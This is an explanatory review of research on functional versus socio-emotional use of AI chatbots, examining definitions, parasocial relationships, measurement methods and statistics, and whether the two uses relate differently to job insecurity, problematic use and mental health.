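# Functional and socio-emotional use of AI chatbots: definitions, measurement and links to job insecurity, problematic use and mental health

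## The claim that there are two patterns of use, and where it came from

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek are programs that answer written or spoken messages in ordinary language. Researchers speak of functional use when a person wants information, a solution or a finished task, such as help with a statistics assignment. They speak of socio-emotional use when a person wants company, comfort, help with feelings or a relationship, for example when someone who cannot sleep wants to talk about a break-up. The same person can use a chatbot in both ways.

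Several researchers think that functional and socio-emotional use are associated with different problems. In *Mapping generative AI use in the human brain*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026) write that functional use has been linked to job insecurity (a worker's sense of being unable to keep their job), while socio-emotional use "relates more strongly to problematic use", meaning use that is hard to control and damages other parts of life. They call this evidence "initial work" and give it as the reason for their own study, in which they looked for matching differences in the grades, mental health and brain structure of 222 students in China. They did not measure job insecurity or problematic use, so the claim rests on the three studies they cite for it.

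They cite all three papers together at the end of the sentence, without saying which supports which half. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and held a 28-day randomized trial that 981 people completed. Their outcomes were loneliness, social contact, emotional dependence and problematic use, none of which concerns jobs. Hu, Mao and Kim (2023), in *How social anxiety leads to problematic use of conversational AI*, surveyed 516 users about their social anxiety, loneliness, tendency to brood, perception of the AI as having a mind, and problematic use. Hedrih (2023), in *People with social anxiety more likely to become overdependent*, describes the questionnaires Hu, Mao and Kim used, none of which asks what people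 wanted from the AI. Of the three, only Chen, Xue, Li and Luo (2025), which compares instrumental with emotional support in employees' interactions with AI, could support the half about job insecurity.

So the sentence joins findings from quite different groups of people, and one of its three sources did not separate the two uses at all. Another contains a result that sits awkwardly with it. In the trial by Phang and colleagues, participants with instructions to hold personal conversations reported less problematic use at the end than participants who could talk about anything, once the researchers allowed for time spent, although the difference faded among people who used the chatbot for longer. This hardly sinks the claim, since reflecting on a treasured memory because an experimenter asked for it is not the same as turning to a chatbot for a friend. It does mean that the claim needs checking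 piece by piece. Four things have to be true for it to hold in its full form:

1. The two uses can be defined apart, so that someone with the definitions in hand could say which kind a given conversation is.
2. They can be measured apart, so that a high score for one is not just a high score for liking chatbots.
3. Their correlates differ: functional use goes with job insecurity more than socio-emotional use does, and socio-emotional use goes with problematic use more than functional use does.
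4. The kind of use, and not the kind of person, accounts for the difference.

Saying that a pattern of use "has been linked" to an outcome does not strictly mean that it causes the outcome, but most readers care about the causal claim and can easily infer it. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that AI tools exert "distinct effects depending on usage patterns and motivations", though their discussion allows that distress may come first and lead people to use the chatbot. The difference matters in practice. If lonely people seek company from chatbots and, separately, find it hard to stop doing anything that soothes them, a company that steered them away from intimate conversations would change what they talked about without making it easier for them to stop.

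### Older versions of the distinction

The distinction between getting things done and looking after feelings is much older than chatbots. The sociologist Robert F. Bales used it to study meetings. *A Set of Categories for the Analysis of Small Group Interaction* (Bales, 1950) describes a method in which a trained observer sits with a group and sorts every act into one of twelve categories. Six belong to the "task" area: asking for and giving information, opinions and suggestions. The other six are "social-emotional", three of them friendly (such as joking or agreeing) and three unfriendly (such as disagreeing or running someone down). In Bales's imaginary meeting, a chairman's reminder about the budget is classed as a task act, and a bored member's sighing and studying his fingernails is classed as tension, one of the social-emotional categories.

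Bales had scored 22,970 real acts by then, in groups that ranged from nursery-school children to college faculty. His counts add up to about 66% of acts dealing with the group's task. The other third were social-emotional, with 21% friendly and 13% unfriendly. He warned that he did not know how biased this collection was.

He classed expressing a feeling or a wish as a task act, in the same category as giving an opinion, but he treated asking for help as a sign of tension and put it on the social-emotional side. His boundary therefore did not separate thinking from feeling. His observers could have disagreed about how to classify a message like "I'm going to fail this exam, please help me."

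Bales sorted acts into two kinds, and Parsons and Bales (1956) extended the idea to people. They carried it from small decision-making groups to the American family, where one parent was supposed to specialize in tasks and the other in socio-emotional matters. *Roles and Gender* (Peplau, 1983) quotes Morris Zelditch, who called the task specialist the "boss-manager" and final judge, and the socio-emotional specialist the "comforter" and "consoler". Sorting people this way adds an assumption, because acts can come in two kinds even if people do not. A group may have one member who leads on the work and another who leads on morale, but across all its members, those who do much of one may also do much of the other. Likewise, people who use chatbots heavily for functional purposes could easily also use them heavily for socio-emotional ones.

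Social-support research, which studies what people do for one another in hard times, makes a similar distinction. Emotional support means sympathy and reassurance, while instrumental support means practical help such as a loan or a lift to the hospital. Many researchers in that field count advice as a further kind, informational support. The chatbot studies borrowed the vocabulary but tend to group advice with practical help. Wang and colleagues, for example, asked students how much they used chatbots for "functional support", with advice as the first example, and asked separately how much they used them for "socio-emotional support".

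A third source is the uses-and-gratifications tradition in media research, in which researchers study what people get out of a newspaper, a radio serial or a website, starting from people's own stated reasons for using it. Researchers in this tradition were surveying chatbot users before ChatGPT existed. Productivity was the most common reason people gave for using chatbots, and entertainment and sociability were less common.

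These traditions classify different things. An observer in the style of Bales would look at what a user types, a social-support researcher would look at the help the user receives, and a uses-and-gratifications researcher would look at why the user opened the app. The three usually agree. But a man who asks for a recipe every evening because he wants company would be a functional user by the first two standards and a socio-emotional user by the third.

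### The statistics in these studies

Most of the evidence on the two uses consists of correlations. A correlation (*r*) measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. If five people talk to a chatbot for comfort on 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 days a week, and score 2, 6, 4, 10 and 8 respectively on a questionnaire about problematic use, *r* is 0.8. Real correlations in this field are far lower. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with the other, so an *r* of 0.2, which would be a respectable finding here, corresponds to 4%.

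A regression coefficient gives the slope of the same relation. For these five people it is 1.6, so each additional day of use goes with 1.6 more points on the questionnaire. Because the coefficient depends on the units, researchers often restate it in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. A regression can also include several predictors, and each coefficient then describes the relation between that predictor and the outcome among people who are alike on the other predictors.

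Partial correlation does something similar for *r*: it removes the part of a correlation that a third quantity can account for. Suppose socio-emotional use and problematic use correlate at 0.30, and loneliness correlates at 0.50 with each of them. The formula is

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

where *x* and *y* are the two quantities of interest and *z* is the third. Here it gives (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.07. Nearly all of the original link has gone. The choice of *z* therefore matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues controlled for sex and age, and found that the two uses then correlated at only 0.05, but nobody supposes that sex and age exhaust the differences between people. Nor is it always right to control for more. If chatbot use makes people lonely and loneliness makes them use it compulsively, removing loneliness removes part of the very effect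 in question.

A cross-sectional study measures everything at one time, so it can't establish which of two related things led to the other. If a survey found that employees who use chatbots daily worry more about their jobs, they might have become worried after watching the software do their work, or they might have already been worried and started using it to keep pace.

Factor analysis tests whether a set of questions reflects one underlying trait or several. For example, a survey might ask three questions about getting tasks done and three about comfort. If answers within each group correlate with each other but not with answers in the other group, the analysis will find two factors. If people who say yes to one question say yes to all six, it will find a single factor, which might just be enthusiasm for chatbots. The method needs several questions for each trait, so it cannot be used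 on a study like that of Wang and colleagues, who asked one question about each use.

### What it takes to show two separate profiles

Suppose one team finds that functional use correlates at 0.25 with job insecurity among office workers, and another finds that socio-emotional use correlates at 0.30 with problematic use among internet users. Even if both findings are sound, they don't show that the two uses relate differently to these outcomes, because two uses and two outcomes make four correlations and only two are known. If functional use also correlates at 0.30 with problematic use, and socio-emotional use at 0.25 with job insecurity, the two uses relate to the outcomes in the same way.

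This worry is plausible. In Wang and colleagues' data, social anxiety correlated about equally with socio-emotional use (0.148) and functional use (0.142), so the first correlation doesn't show that socio-emotional users are particularly distressed.

The four correlations also have to come from the same people. Most students have no job to lose, and a sample of employees leaves out many of the people who might rely most on a chatbot for company. If the correlations come from different groups, a gap between them may reflect differences between the groups. Measuring both uses in each person also lets researchers put them into one regression and see what each adds with the other use and total time spent held constant.

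Researchers also have to test the difference between the two correlations. A common shortcut is to report that one is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce a correlation so large, and that the other is not. With 200 people, an *r* of 0.15 passes the usual threshold and an *r* of 0.12 fails it, even though the difference between them is negligible. In a sample of that size, if the two uses are unrelated to each other, their correlations with an outcome must differ by roughly 0.2 before chance is an unlikely explanation. Correlations in this field are often smaller than that, so many samples are too small to show a difference between the two uses.

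The gaps must also run in opposite directions. If socio-emotional use were more strongly associated than functional use with both job insecurity and problematic use, the finding would be that one group of users is worse off on both measures, which is not what Wang and colleagues report.

Even a real difference between the correlations for functional and socio-emotional use can come from the questionnaire. Correlations shrink when a measure is noisy or when nearly everyone gives the same answer. On Wang and colleagues' seven-point scales, functional use had a standard deviation of 0.86, compared with 1.32 for socio-emotional use, because most of the students used chatbots a good deal for their work. This smaller spread made functional use less likely to correlate strongly with other measures.

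A study that met all these conditions might still not show whether the kind of use affects people's wellbeing. To find out, researchers have to assign the kind of use at random, as Phang and colleagues did with conversation topics, or follow the same people long enough to see whether changes in how they use the chatbot come before changes in their wellbeing.

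## What counts as functional and what as socio-emotional use

Functional use includes epistemic and instrumental use. In epistemic use a person wants to find something out, such as how a mortgage works. In instrumental use the person wants something done, such as a cover letter written. One exchange often serves both purposes, as when a student asks what a regression coefficient means in order to finish an assignment. But a person can also read about the fall of Constantinople out of curiosity, or have a chatbot translate an email into Polish without learning any Polish. Some papers call all functional use "instrumental", which hides a difference that could matter for job insecurity. An accountant who asks a chatbot to explain a new tax rule may get better at her job, while one who has it write a client's report sees it do work she would otherwise have done herself.

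Socio-emotional use is a looser bundle, made up of companionship, emotion regulation and parasocial relationships.

In companionship, people use the chatbot as company, a friend or a partner. *Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Measurement of Machine Companionship*, a review of 71 works from 2017 to 2025, defines machine companionship as a coordinated connection that lasts over time, feels good to the person and is "autotelic", meaning valued for its own sake. A man who talks about football with a chatbot every evening has a companion in this sense, but one who uses it to go over his accounts does not, even if he enjoys it. Requiring the connection to feel good is a problem for research on problematic use, because it excludes people who keep going back to a chatbot that makes them miserable.

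Emotion regulation is anything a person does to change which feelings they have or how strong those feelings are. With a chatbot, that might mean asking for a breathing exercise or talking through a quarrel until it seems less serious. A parasocial relationship is a bond that a person feels with a figure that does not return it.

Each of the three can occur without the others. A woman who is afraid of flying might open a chatbot at the departure gate, follow its advice on breathing and never think of it again. She has regulated an emotion without company or a bond. The football fan might be in a good mood before he starts, and might not mind if the manufacturer replaced his chatbot with another. A programmer who has only used a chatbot for work might be sad when the manufacturer withdraws it. So two people with the same high score for socio-emotional use may have very little in common. Wang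 and colleagues asked only one question about "socio-emotional support", so they could not distinguish the nervous flyer from the football fan.

### Whether a bond with a chatbot is parasocial

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the word "parasocial" in 1956 for the bonds that audiences formed with television performers. They distinguished parasocial interaction, which happens while the program is on, from a parasocial relationship, which lasts between programs. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) treats that distinction as still fundamental. The AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction*, a university reference page, gives the example of a nightly news anchor who doesn't know that a particular viewer exists. The viewer talks back to the anchor, misses the anchor on vacation days and trusts the anchor's account of events more than a stranger's.

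People use "parasocial" for connections with chatbots as well as with news anchors, even though only the chatbot answers. Cambridge Dictionary chose it as word of the year for 2025, and the definition in the University of Cambridge's *Why people form parasocial relationships* (2025) covers a felt connection with a celebrity, a fictional character or an artificial intelligence. The dictionary added AI to its definition only in September 2025, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Feel a Connection to a Celebrity You've Never Met?* (2025).

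Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that it is a mistake to call relationships with chatbots parasocial. Horton and Wohl described the viewer's experience as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". Banks replies that a conversation with a chatbot has none of these features. Each message depends on the one before, the user and the program both steer the conversation, and many chatbots adapt to their users over time. Users also put in effort, whereas a viewer can switch off. Banks defines reciprocity as "conditional exchanges that are mutually contingent", which require neither feelings nor intentions. Banks also thinks the word "parasocial" does harm, because it suggests that the relationship is unreal, which adds to the stigma on people who have one, and because it encourages researchers to study chatbots as if they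 were broadcasts and so overlook things like how trust is repaired after a quarrel.

The case for keeping the word "parasocial" is that a chatbot neither understands the user nor returns the user's affection. Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, argue that a chatbot picks likely words without grasping the situation, so an apparent dialogue is "two lines of unidirectional communication". The user fills in the missing context and experiences the result as a conversation. Maeda and Quan-Haase do not think users are deluded, since a person may treat the program as somebody out of habitual politeness or for fun while knowing what it is. Part of their argument is out of date, because it relies on the idea that chatbots handle words with no connection to anything outside the text, and chatbots now look at photographs, search the web and run programs. But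 a chatbot could do all of these things and still not return a user's affection.

Banks's definition of reciprocity is very thin, as Banks admits. A vending machine nearly meets it, because the customer puts in a coin, the machine gives a drink, and whether the customer puts in another coin depends on the drink. Banks answers the objection that users merely project feelings onto the chatbot by arguing that people project feelings onto dogs too, yet nobody calls life with a dog parasocial. The comparison is weak because most dog owners believe, with some reason, that the dog is fond of them, whereas many people who love a chatbot doubt that it feels anything. Banks's claim that nobody has proved what chatbots can or cannot feel is stronger.

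Much of the dispute comes from confusing whether a chatbot replies with whether it returns the user's feelings. Liu (2025), in *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?*, reviewed the research and found that researchers tend to misread parasocial interaction as a matter of reciprocity and sociability. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) extends the concept to agents that can "talk back". Griffin and Powell (2025), in *Alexa, what do you mean to me?*, place people's relationships with smart speakers along a "Parasocial Relationship Spectrum". Breckner, Neumayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Changing Nature of Human-AI Relations*, warn that the many new terms invite "jingle and jangle fallacies", in which researchers use one word for different things or different words for the same thing.

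The word "parasocial" is suitable if it means only a felt bond that the other party does not return. It becomes misleading when researchers assume that whatever is true of television viewers is also true of chatbot users. Unlike a television anchor, a chatbot can ask a user why she is crying, and its reply might comfort her or make it harder for her to close the app. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play with chatbots, suggests that such tailored replies create an illusion of reciprocity that could make the bond stronger than the one-way kind.

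### Competence and relatedness

In a study of employees, Chen, Xue, Li and Luo separate the two uses more theoretically. They compare instrumental and emotional support from AI on four points: the content of the exchange, the need it serves, how employees see themselves and how they see the AI. Instrumental support serves the need for competence, or feeling able to do things well, while emotional support serves the need for relatedness, or feeling connected to others.

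If this is right, there is reason to expect the two kinds of use to have different correlates. An employee who relies on a chatbot to do her work well may wonder how much of the competence is hers and see the chatbot as a rival. An employee who tells a chatbot about an argument with his manager has less reason to think it will replace him, but may come to prefer it to people.

Competence and relatedness are two of the three basic needs in self-determination theory, an established psychological theory of motivation; the third is autonomy. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, applied all three needs to Reddit discussions about seeking emotional support from chatbots, and their scheme differs from that of Chen and colleagues. Huang and colleagues put companionship and intimacy under relatedness, but coping strategies and psychological guidance under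 competence, and reflection on moral, existential or spiritual questions under autonomy.

This is a sensible way to sort posts, though it doesn't prove other views wrong. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to get through a panic attack has gained an ability. The usual definitions count this as socio-emotional use because the person wanted help with a feeling, but it serves the need that Chen and colleagues assign to instrumental support. Someone who asks whether they still believe in God may want neither a skill nor company. So, at least for emotion regulation, the need behind an exchange cannot determine which kind of use it is. The test works better for companionship, where the need is plainly relatedness.

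### Four criteria and some hard cases

Researchers can classify a conversation by its topic, by the user's motive, by the user's felt relation to the chatbot, or by the effect on the user. The four usually agree, but not on cases like these:

| Case | Topic | Motive | Felt relation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether to leave a partner | Socio-emotional | Either or both | Usually functional | Either or both |
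| Rehearsing a job interview to calm nerves | Functional | Socio-emotional | Functional | Both |
| Romantic role-play for fun | Socio-emotional | Neither | Unclear | Mostly socio-emotional |
| Naming and thanking a coding assistant | Functional | Functional | Perhaps socio-emotional | Functional |
| Looking up symptoms of depression | Socio-emotional | Usually functional | Functional | Either or both |

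The same question to a chatbot can be functional or socio-emotional use, depending on what the user wants. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner may want to know what happens to a joint lease, or may want reassurance. Similarly, a student writing an essay, a worried mother and a man who has not slept for a week could all ask about symptoms of depression in the same words, but only the man is likely to want comfort as well as information.

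The interview rehearsal is harder to classify because the transcript would consist of questions about strengths and weaknesses and wouldn't reveal the motive. Huang and colleagues found people using chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations and counted this as a way of getting emotional support. The candidate probably feels calmer because practice has improved her answers. One could coherently say that she uses the chatbot functionally to regulate an emotion, but a coder could then put this use in both categories.

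Role-play for fun fits neither definition. A woman who plays a gangster's fiancée wants entertainment, and the gangster's tender words are part of the story, as they would be in a novel. A classifier that sorts by topic will still label the chat as romance. But the boundary can shift. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* describes role-players who skipped real-life commitments to spend more time on the site.

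A programmer's politeness to a coding assistant is poor evidence of a bond. Maeda and Quan-Haase hold that a user in a parasocial relationship may feel compelled to communicate in ways that go beyond what the system needs, and they list default politeness as one possible reason. But many people say "please" and "thank you" to software, so these words alone don't establish a parasocial relationship. Giving the assistant a name is slightly better evidence, and whether the programmer minds when it is gone would be better still.

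The share of people counted as using chatbots for companionship depends heavily on the criterion. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, and 237 of them donated their chat histories. When asked to pick one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% picked companionship. When they described the relationship in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' language models classed as companionship.

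The published figures can also be used to check how often motive and felt relation agree for the same person. Of the people who did not pick companionship as their main reason, 46.8% still described the relationship in companionship terms, or 41% of the whole sample. About 10% of the sample met both criteria, 2% met only the motive criterion and 47% met neither. The two criteria therefore put 57% of people in the same class, compared with the 49% expected if the answers were unrelated.

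Some of this disagreement comes from the questions. A person who uses Character.AI mainly for fun, and for company second, counts as not seeking companionship, because the survey allowed only one main reason. The chat figure overstates companionship use, because one such conversation was enough to count and donors gave an average of about 20 conversations. It is also hard to reconcile with another number in the paper, that 47.8% of the donors who had not named companionship as their main reason had such a conversation. Both can be true only if at least 86% of donors had named it, so the two percentages probably rest on different counts. Better questions would not remove all of the disagreement, because people also form bonds they did not seek. More than half of those who came to Character.AI mainly for entertainment described the relationship in terms like "friend" or "emotional support".

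Motive is the best basis for defining functional and socio-emotional use, because it is what people ordinarily mean by using a thing *for* something. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) takes a similar view of design, arguing that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same software and that a companion is distinguished by its relational purpose. Effect is the worst basis. If researchers counted a conversation as socio-emotional whenever it changed how the user felt, they could not test whether socio-emotional use affects people's feelings. Felt relation describes a person and a chatbot over weeks or months, so it cannot classify a single conversation, but it is what researchers need to know when they study a parasocial relationship.

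Classifying use by motive also has a serious drawback, because only users can report their motives, and they are not always sure why they opened an app. Researchers can identify the topic from a transcript, so the largest studies rely on topic instead. The table suggests that researchers who do this will count some worried fact-finding as socio-emotional use and fail to count practicing interview answers to calm down.

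### People whose chatbot is both companion and assistant

The hard cases so far concern single conversations. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, compared overall patterns of use among heavy users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI presents mainly as an assistant, and Replika, which is sold as a companion. They surveyed 101 users of each, recruited through social media and a site that pays people to take part in studies. All had used the chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The researchers then interviewed 15 people from each group for 45 to 90 minutes.

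In the survey, people ranked 16 roles by how well they fitted their chatbot, with 16 as the highest. These are the average ranks for some of the roles:

| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Tool | 14.0 | 7.8 |
| Advisor | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Teammate | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" and "tool" highest, and Replika users ranked "friend" first, as one would expect from the companies' marketing. But both groups also ranked "advisor" high, and Replika users ranked "assistant" and "partner" equally. Advice seems to be both a functional and a socio-emotional use, which fits the difficulty of classifying the question about leaving a partner above.

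The interviews showed more mixing of the two kinds of use. Fourteen of the 15 Replika users mainly wanted companionship, and 13 of the 15 ChatGPT users mainly wanted to get things done. But about half of the Replika users also used it for practical purposes, such as help with writing or practice in a foreign language, and about a third of the ChatGPT users had used it for emotional support. Manoli and colleagues call this "fluid use". One woman kept the two uses apart by having two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, but then asked the mentor for advice about her relationship with the friend. Two men used Replika as a diary. Most people in both groups also said "please" and "thank you" during tasks and asked for things like ideas for a free afternoon, which the researchers found hard to classify as either functional or socio-emotional.

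Manoli and colleagues suggest that the survey and the interviews differ because people's ideas of what each chatbot is for lag behind how they use it. The methods may also explain the difference. In a ranking, a ChatGPT user who values it highly as a friend but even more as a tool, tutor and assistant must place "friend" below those roles. Everyone's 16 ranks average 8.5, so nobody can rank every role high or every role low. Interviews don't have this limit. The interviewees had also volunteered, and people with an interesting relationship to describe may have been more eager to do so.

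The two groups of users had similar personalities. Replika users reported more depression (an average of 4.3 against 3.1). They also reported more loneliness and anxiety, but those differences were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The depression result does not show a link with socio-emotional use, because it compares customers of two products who also differed in education and income, and many of them used their chatbot for both functional and socio-emotional purposes. Researchers who infer the kind of use from the app will misclassify many people. Earlier studies that Manoli and colleagues cite found that around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion, and that around a tenth of Replika users used it for practical purposes.

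The interviews covered 30 heavy users, so the proportions would not carry over to ordinary users who open a chatbot twice a week. This matters less for the claim about two patterns, which is largely about heavy users because they are the most likely to have a problem.

### From tasks to companionship

One ChatGPT user in the interviews, a 37-year-old man in Spain, began by asking general medical questions after doctors diagnosed his son with a chronic condition. Later he also confided in the chatbot and looked to it for emotional support. Another man began confiding in it when he moved to a new city and felt isolated. If many people move from tasks to companionship, the two uses may be stages, and a person's survey classification will depend on when they answer.

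The largest body of evidence on how functional use turns into socio-emotional use comes from a Reddit forum for people in relationships with AI. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts. Of these, 10.2% described a relationship that had grown unintentionally out of productivity-focused use, and 6.5% described deliberately seeking a companion. The researchers conclude that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally".

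That claim is too strong. The two figures add up to 16.7%, so five posts in six were classed as neither. Of the roughly 250 posts classed as one or the other, about 61% described an unintended start, so intended starts were not rare. The sample also consisted of the forum's most popular posts, which may favour unintended starts because they make better stories. When a second language model repeated the classification, its answers agreed only moderately with the first model's, with an average correlation of 0.52 on the questions that had a single answer.

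Like the stories, the choice of product suggests that people who choose a general-purpose chatbot as a companion have very often used it for something else first. Relationships with ChatGPT or other OpenAI systems were mentioned in 36.7% of posts, with Character.AI in 2.6% and with Replika in 1.6%. Some of the gap must be due to Replika having its own forum, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge. But *Large Language Lovers* (2026) also reports that general-purpose chatbots are gaining popularity for support and companionship over platforms built for role-play.

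So some companionship does grow out of functional use. A forum for people in such relationships can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out the millions who asked a chatbot for help with tasks like spreadsheets and formed no attachment. The stories also don't show that functional use was the cause. The father in Spain had two needs, both arising from his son's illness, and the chatbot was already open on his phone. He might have confided in a nurse if he had been talking to one. Heavier task use can also lead to what sounds like dependence without companionship. A 32-year-old woman in the same interviews started with academic help and ended up relying on ChatGPT for everything, until she felt lazy and unable to think for herself.

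### How much of the first premise is left

The first premise, that functional and socio-emotional use can be defined separately, holds up well enough. Wanting a letter written is different from wanting company, even when one person wants both within the hour. But the definitions don't reliably classify conversations, because the text may not show what the user wanted, some conversations serve both wants, and others, such as role-play for fun, serve neither. They classify people and products even less reliably.

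Researchers can avoid much of this problem by measuring separately how much a person uses a chatbot for each purpose. The father in Spain then scores high on both, and nobody has to decide which kind of user he is. This weakens the claim about two patterns but doesn't refute it. Instead of describing two types of user with different troubles, the claim has to mean that among people who use a chatbot equally for tasks, those who use it more for company or comfort have more problematic use, and that among people who use it equally for company or comfort, those who use it more for tasks have more job insecurity. Researchers also need to distinguish kinds of socio-emotional use before testing the claim, since there is no obvious reason why the woman at the departure gate should have the same troubles as a man who is engaged to his chatbot.

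## Measuring the two kinds of use

Researchers can measure functional and socio-emotional use by asking people one question about each, by asking several, or by analyzing chatbot conversations. The results vary widely with the method. Nearly half of people have tried socio-emotional use by one measure, but it makes up less than 1% of conversations by another. The two uses also appear unrelated in one study and closely related in another.

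### One question for each use

Wang and colleagues asked their students two questions about how much they used chatbots. The first was about functional support, with advice, opinions and help with work or study as examples. The second was about socio-emotional support, with confiding in AI, having its company, and forming a friendship or romance with it as examples. Students answered both on a scale from 1 ("never used") to 7 ("extremely frequently use").

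One strength of this measure is that a student can score high on both kinds of use, whereas many surveys make people choose. The Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues allowed only one main use. The supplement to its 2026 journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, gives the wording of the companionship option, which covered both seeing chatbots as a human-like means of interaction with social value and using them to strengthen interactions with other people. Someone who practices small talk with a chatbot before a party would therefore choose the same option as someone who has a chatbot as a romantic partner.

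The wording of Wang and colleagues' questions is still a problem. The functional question gives "advice" as an example, so a student who asks a chatbot how to get over a break-up could reasonably report it under either question, or both. The socio-emotional question asks about confiding, company and romance together. A student who confides in a chatbot every week, but finds the idea of dating one ridiculous, has to give a single number for all three. Some of these students will answer 5 because they confide a lot, and some will answer 2 because they don't want to be taken for someone who dates a chatbot. Nervous flyers who only want a breathing exercise may not think the question applies to them.

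The answers also don't measure amounts of use. One student may consider confiding once a week extremely frequent, while another who does the same considers it rare compared with her use for coursework. Wang and colleagues also asked how many days a week students used chatbots for any purpose. After controlling for sex and age, they found that days of use correlated at 0.459 with functional use and only 0.134 with socio-emotional use. Days of use therefore mostly reflect functional use in this group, so controlling for them does little to account for how much time people spend confiding.

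### Several questions for each use

In their study of employees, Chen, Xue, Li and Luo used four questions about instrumental support from AI and five about emotional support. The most obvious reason to ask more questions is that the accidents of wording and mood partly cancel out. Psychologists call the share of variation in a score that isn't noise its reliability. For an average of *k* questions that correlate with each other at *c*, the reliability is

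*k* × *c* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

If *c* is 0.5, one question has a reliability of 0.50, four questions have 0.80 and five have 0.83.

Having several questions also makes factor analysis possible. Suppose that any two questions about the same use correlate at 0.60 and the two uses correlate at 0.54, the figure Chen and colleagues found. A question about tasks and a question about comfort should then correlate at 0.60 × 0.54, or about 0.32. A two-factor model can reproduce this pattern. A one-factor model that treats all nine questions alike has to predict the same correlation for every pair, and the best-fitting value is about 0.45. That is too low for the 16 pairs of questions about the same use and too high for the 20 pairs that mix the two.

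Researchers often report how well a model fits with the comparative fit index, or CFI. It compares the model with a baseline in which none of the questions are related:

CFI = 1 − (χ²(model) − df(model)) / (χ²(baseline) − df(baseline))

Here χ² measures how far the model's predictions are from the data, and df (degrees of freedom) is the misfit expected by chance. A CFI of 1 means the misfit is no greater than chance would produce. By convention, 0.95 or more is good and less than 0.90 is poor.

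Chen and colleagues' model had a CFI of 0.96 when they kept the two uses separate and 0.80 when they merged them. Subtracting the CFI from 1 gives the model's excess misfit as a share of the baseline model's, so merging the two uses increased the misfit about fivefold, from 4% to 20%.

This is good evidence that the answers don't just reflect enthusiasm for chatbots, because if they did, merging the two uses would not have made the measure worse. It is also the best support so far for the second premise, that the two uses can be measured separately.

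Although the two factors are separate, their scores have a correlation of 0.54 and share about 29% of their variation, so employees who get a lot of one kind of support tend to get a lot of the other. Wording can also produce a factor. If five questions all describe feelings in similar terms, people will answer them alike partly for that reason, and the model cannot separate this effect from a real trait. The comparison shows only that two factors fit better than one. Three might fit better still if companionship and help with feelings are separate, as the definitions suggest. The analysis groups questions, not people, so it doesn't show that the workforce divides into functional users and socio-emotional users.

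The LLM-D12 questionnaire is similarly divided into two parts, but it measures how much people depend on chatbots, so it belongs with the outcomes.

### How much people use a chatbot and how attached they are

Two factors can also fit better than one even when there is hardly any reason to separate them. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* reports a test of a seven-question scale of how intensely people use Character.AI. Some questions are about behavior, such as minutes per day, and others are about attachment, such as whether users would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available. This kind of measure draws on an older Facebook scale, which critics said mixed up using the site with caring about it.

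Separating behavior from attitude improved the model's fit. The CFI rose from 0.96 to 0.98, a change far too large to be due to chance. But the two factors correlated at 0.88, so they shared about 77% of their variance. Using one score or two made no substantial difference to the results, so the researchers kept one.

A statistical test alone can mislead when comparing these models. The one-factor model had a χ² of 161.70 with 14 degrees of freedom, an excess of 147.7 over its degrees of freedom. The two-factor model had a χ² of 100.66 with 13, an excess of 87.7. A drop of 60 is large for one extra degree of freedom, but the CFIs imply a baseline excess of nearly 4,000, and both models removed almost all of it. Merging the factors multiplied the excess by 1.7 here, compared with about five in Chen and colleagues' employee sample.

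Use and attachment are different concepts, but they were very hard to tell apart among users of a platform for talking to invented characters. They may be easier to tell apart elsewhere. For example, an accountant can spend six hours a day with a chatbot and feel no loss when her firm switches to another.

The single score also makes the claim about two patterns harder to test. To see whether socio-emotional use matters apart from heavy use, a researcher has to hold the amount of use constant. If the measure of amount includes being sorry to lose the chatbot, holding it constant also removes part of the bond that makes the use socio-emotional. On average, these users agreed more that they would be sorry (5.01 out of 7) than that chatbots were part of their everyday activity (4.57). Minutes per day would be a better control.

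### Chat logs

Self-reports of chatbot use can be inaccurate because people misremember how they use chatbots, and some don't want to admit to a romantic relationship with one. Companies that run chatbots can avoid both problems by examining the conversations.

Phang and colleagues labelled conversations with 25 classifiers. Each is a prompt that has a language model answer a question about a conversation, or part of one, with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Five check the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, dependence or problematic use. The other twenty detect particular cues. Twelve of these cover what the user writes, such as affectionate language ("You're a great friend") or seeking support, six cover what the chatbot writes, such as calling the user "honey", and two cover an exchange between them. Nobody at OpenAI had to read the conversations, and the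 researchers stored only the labels.

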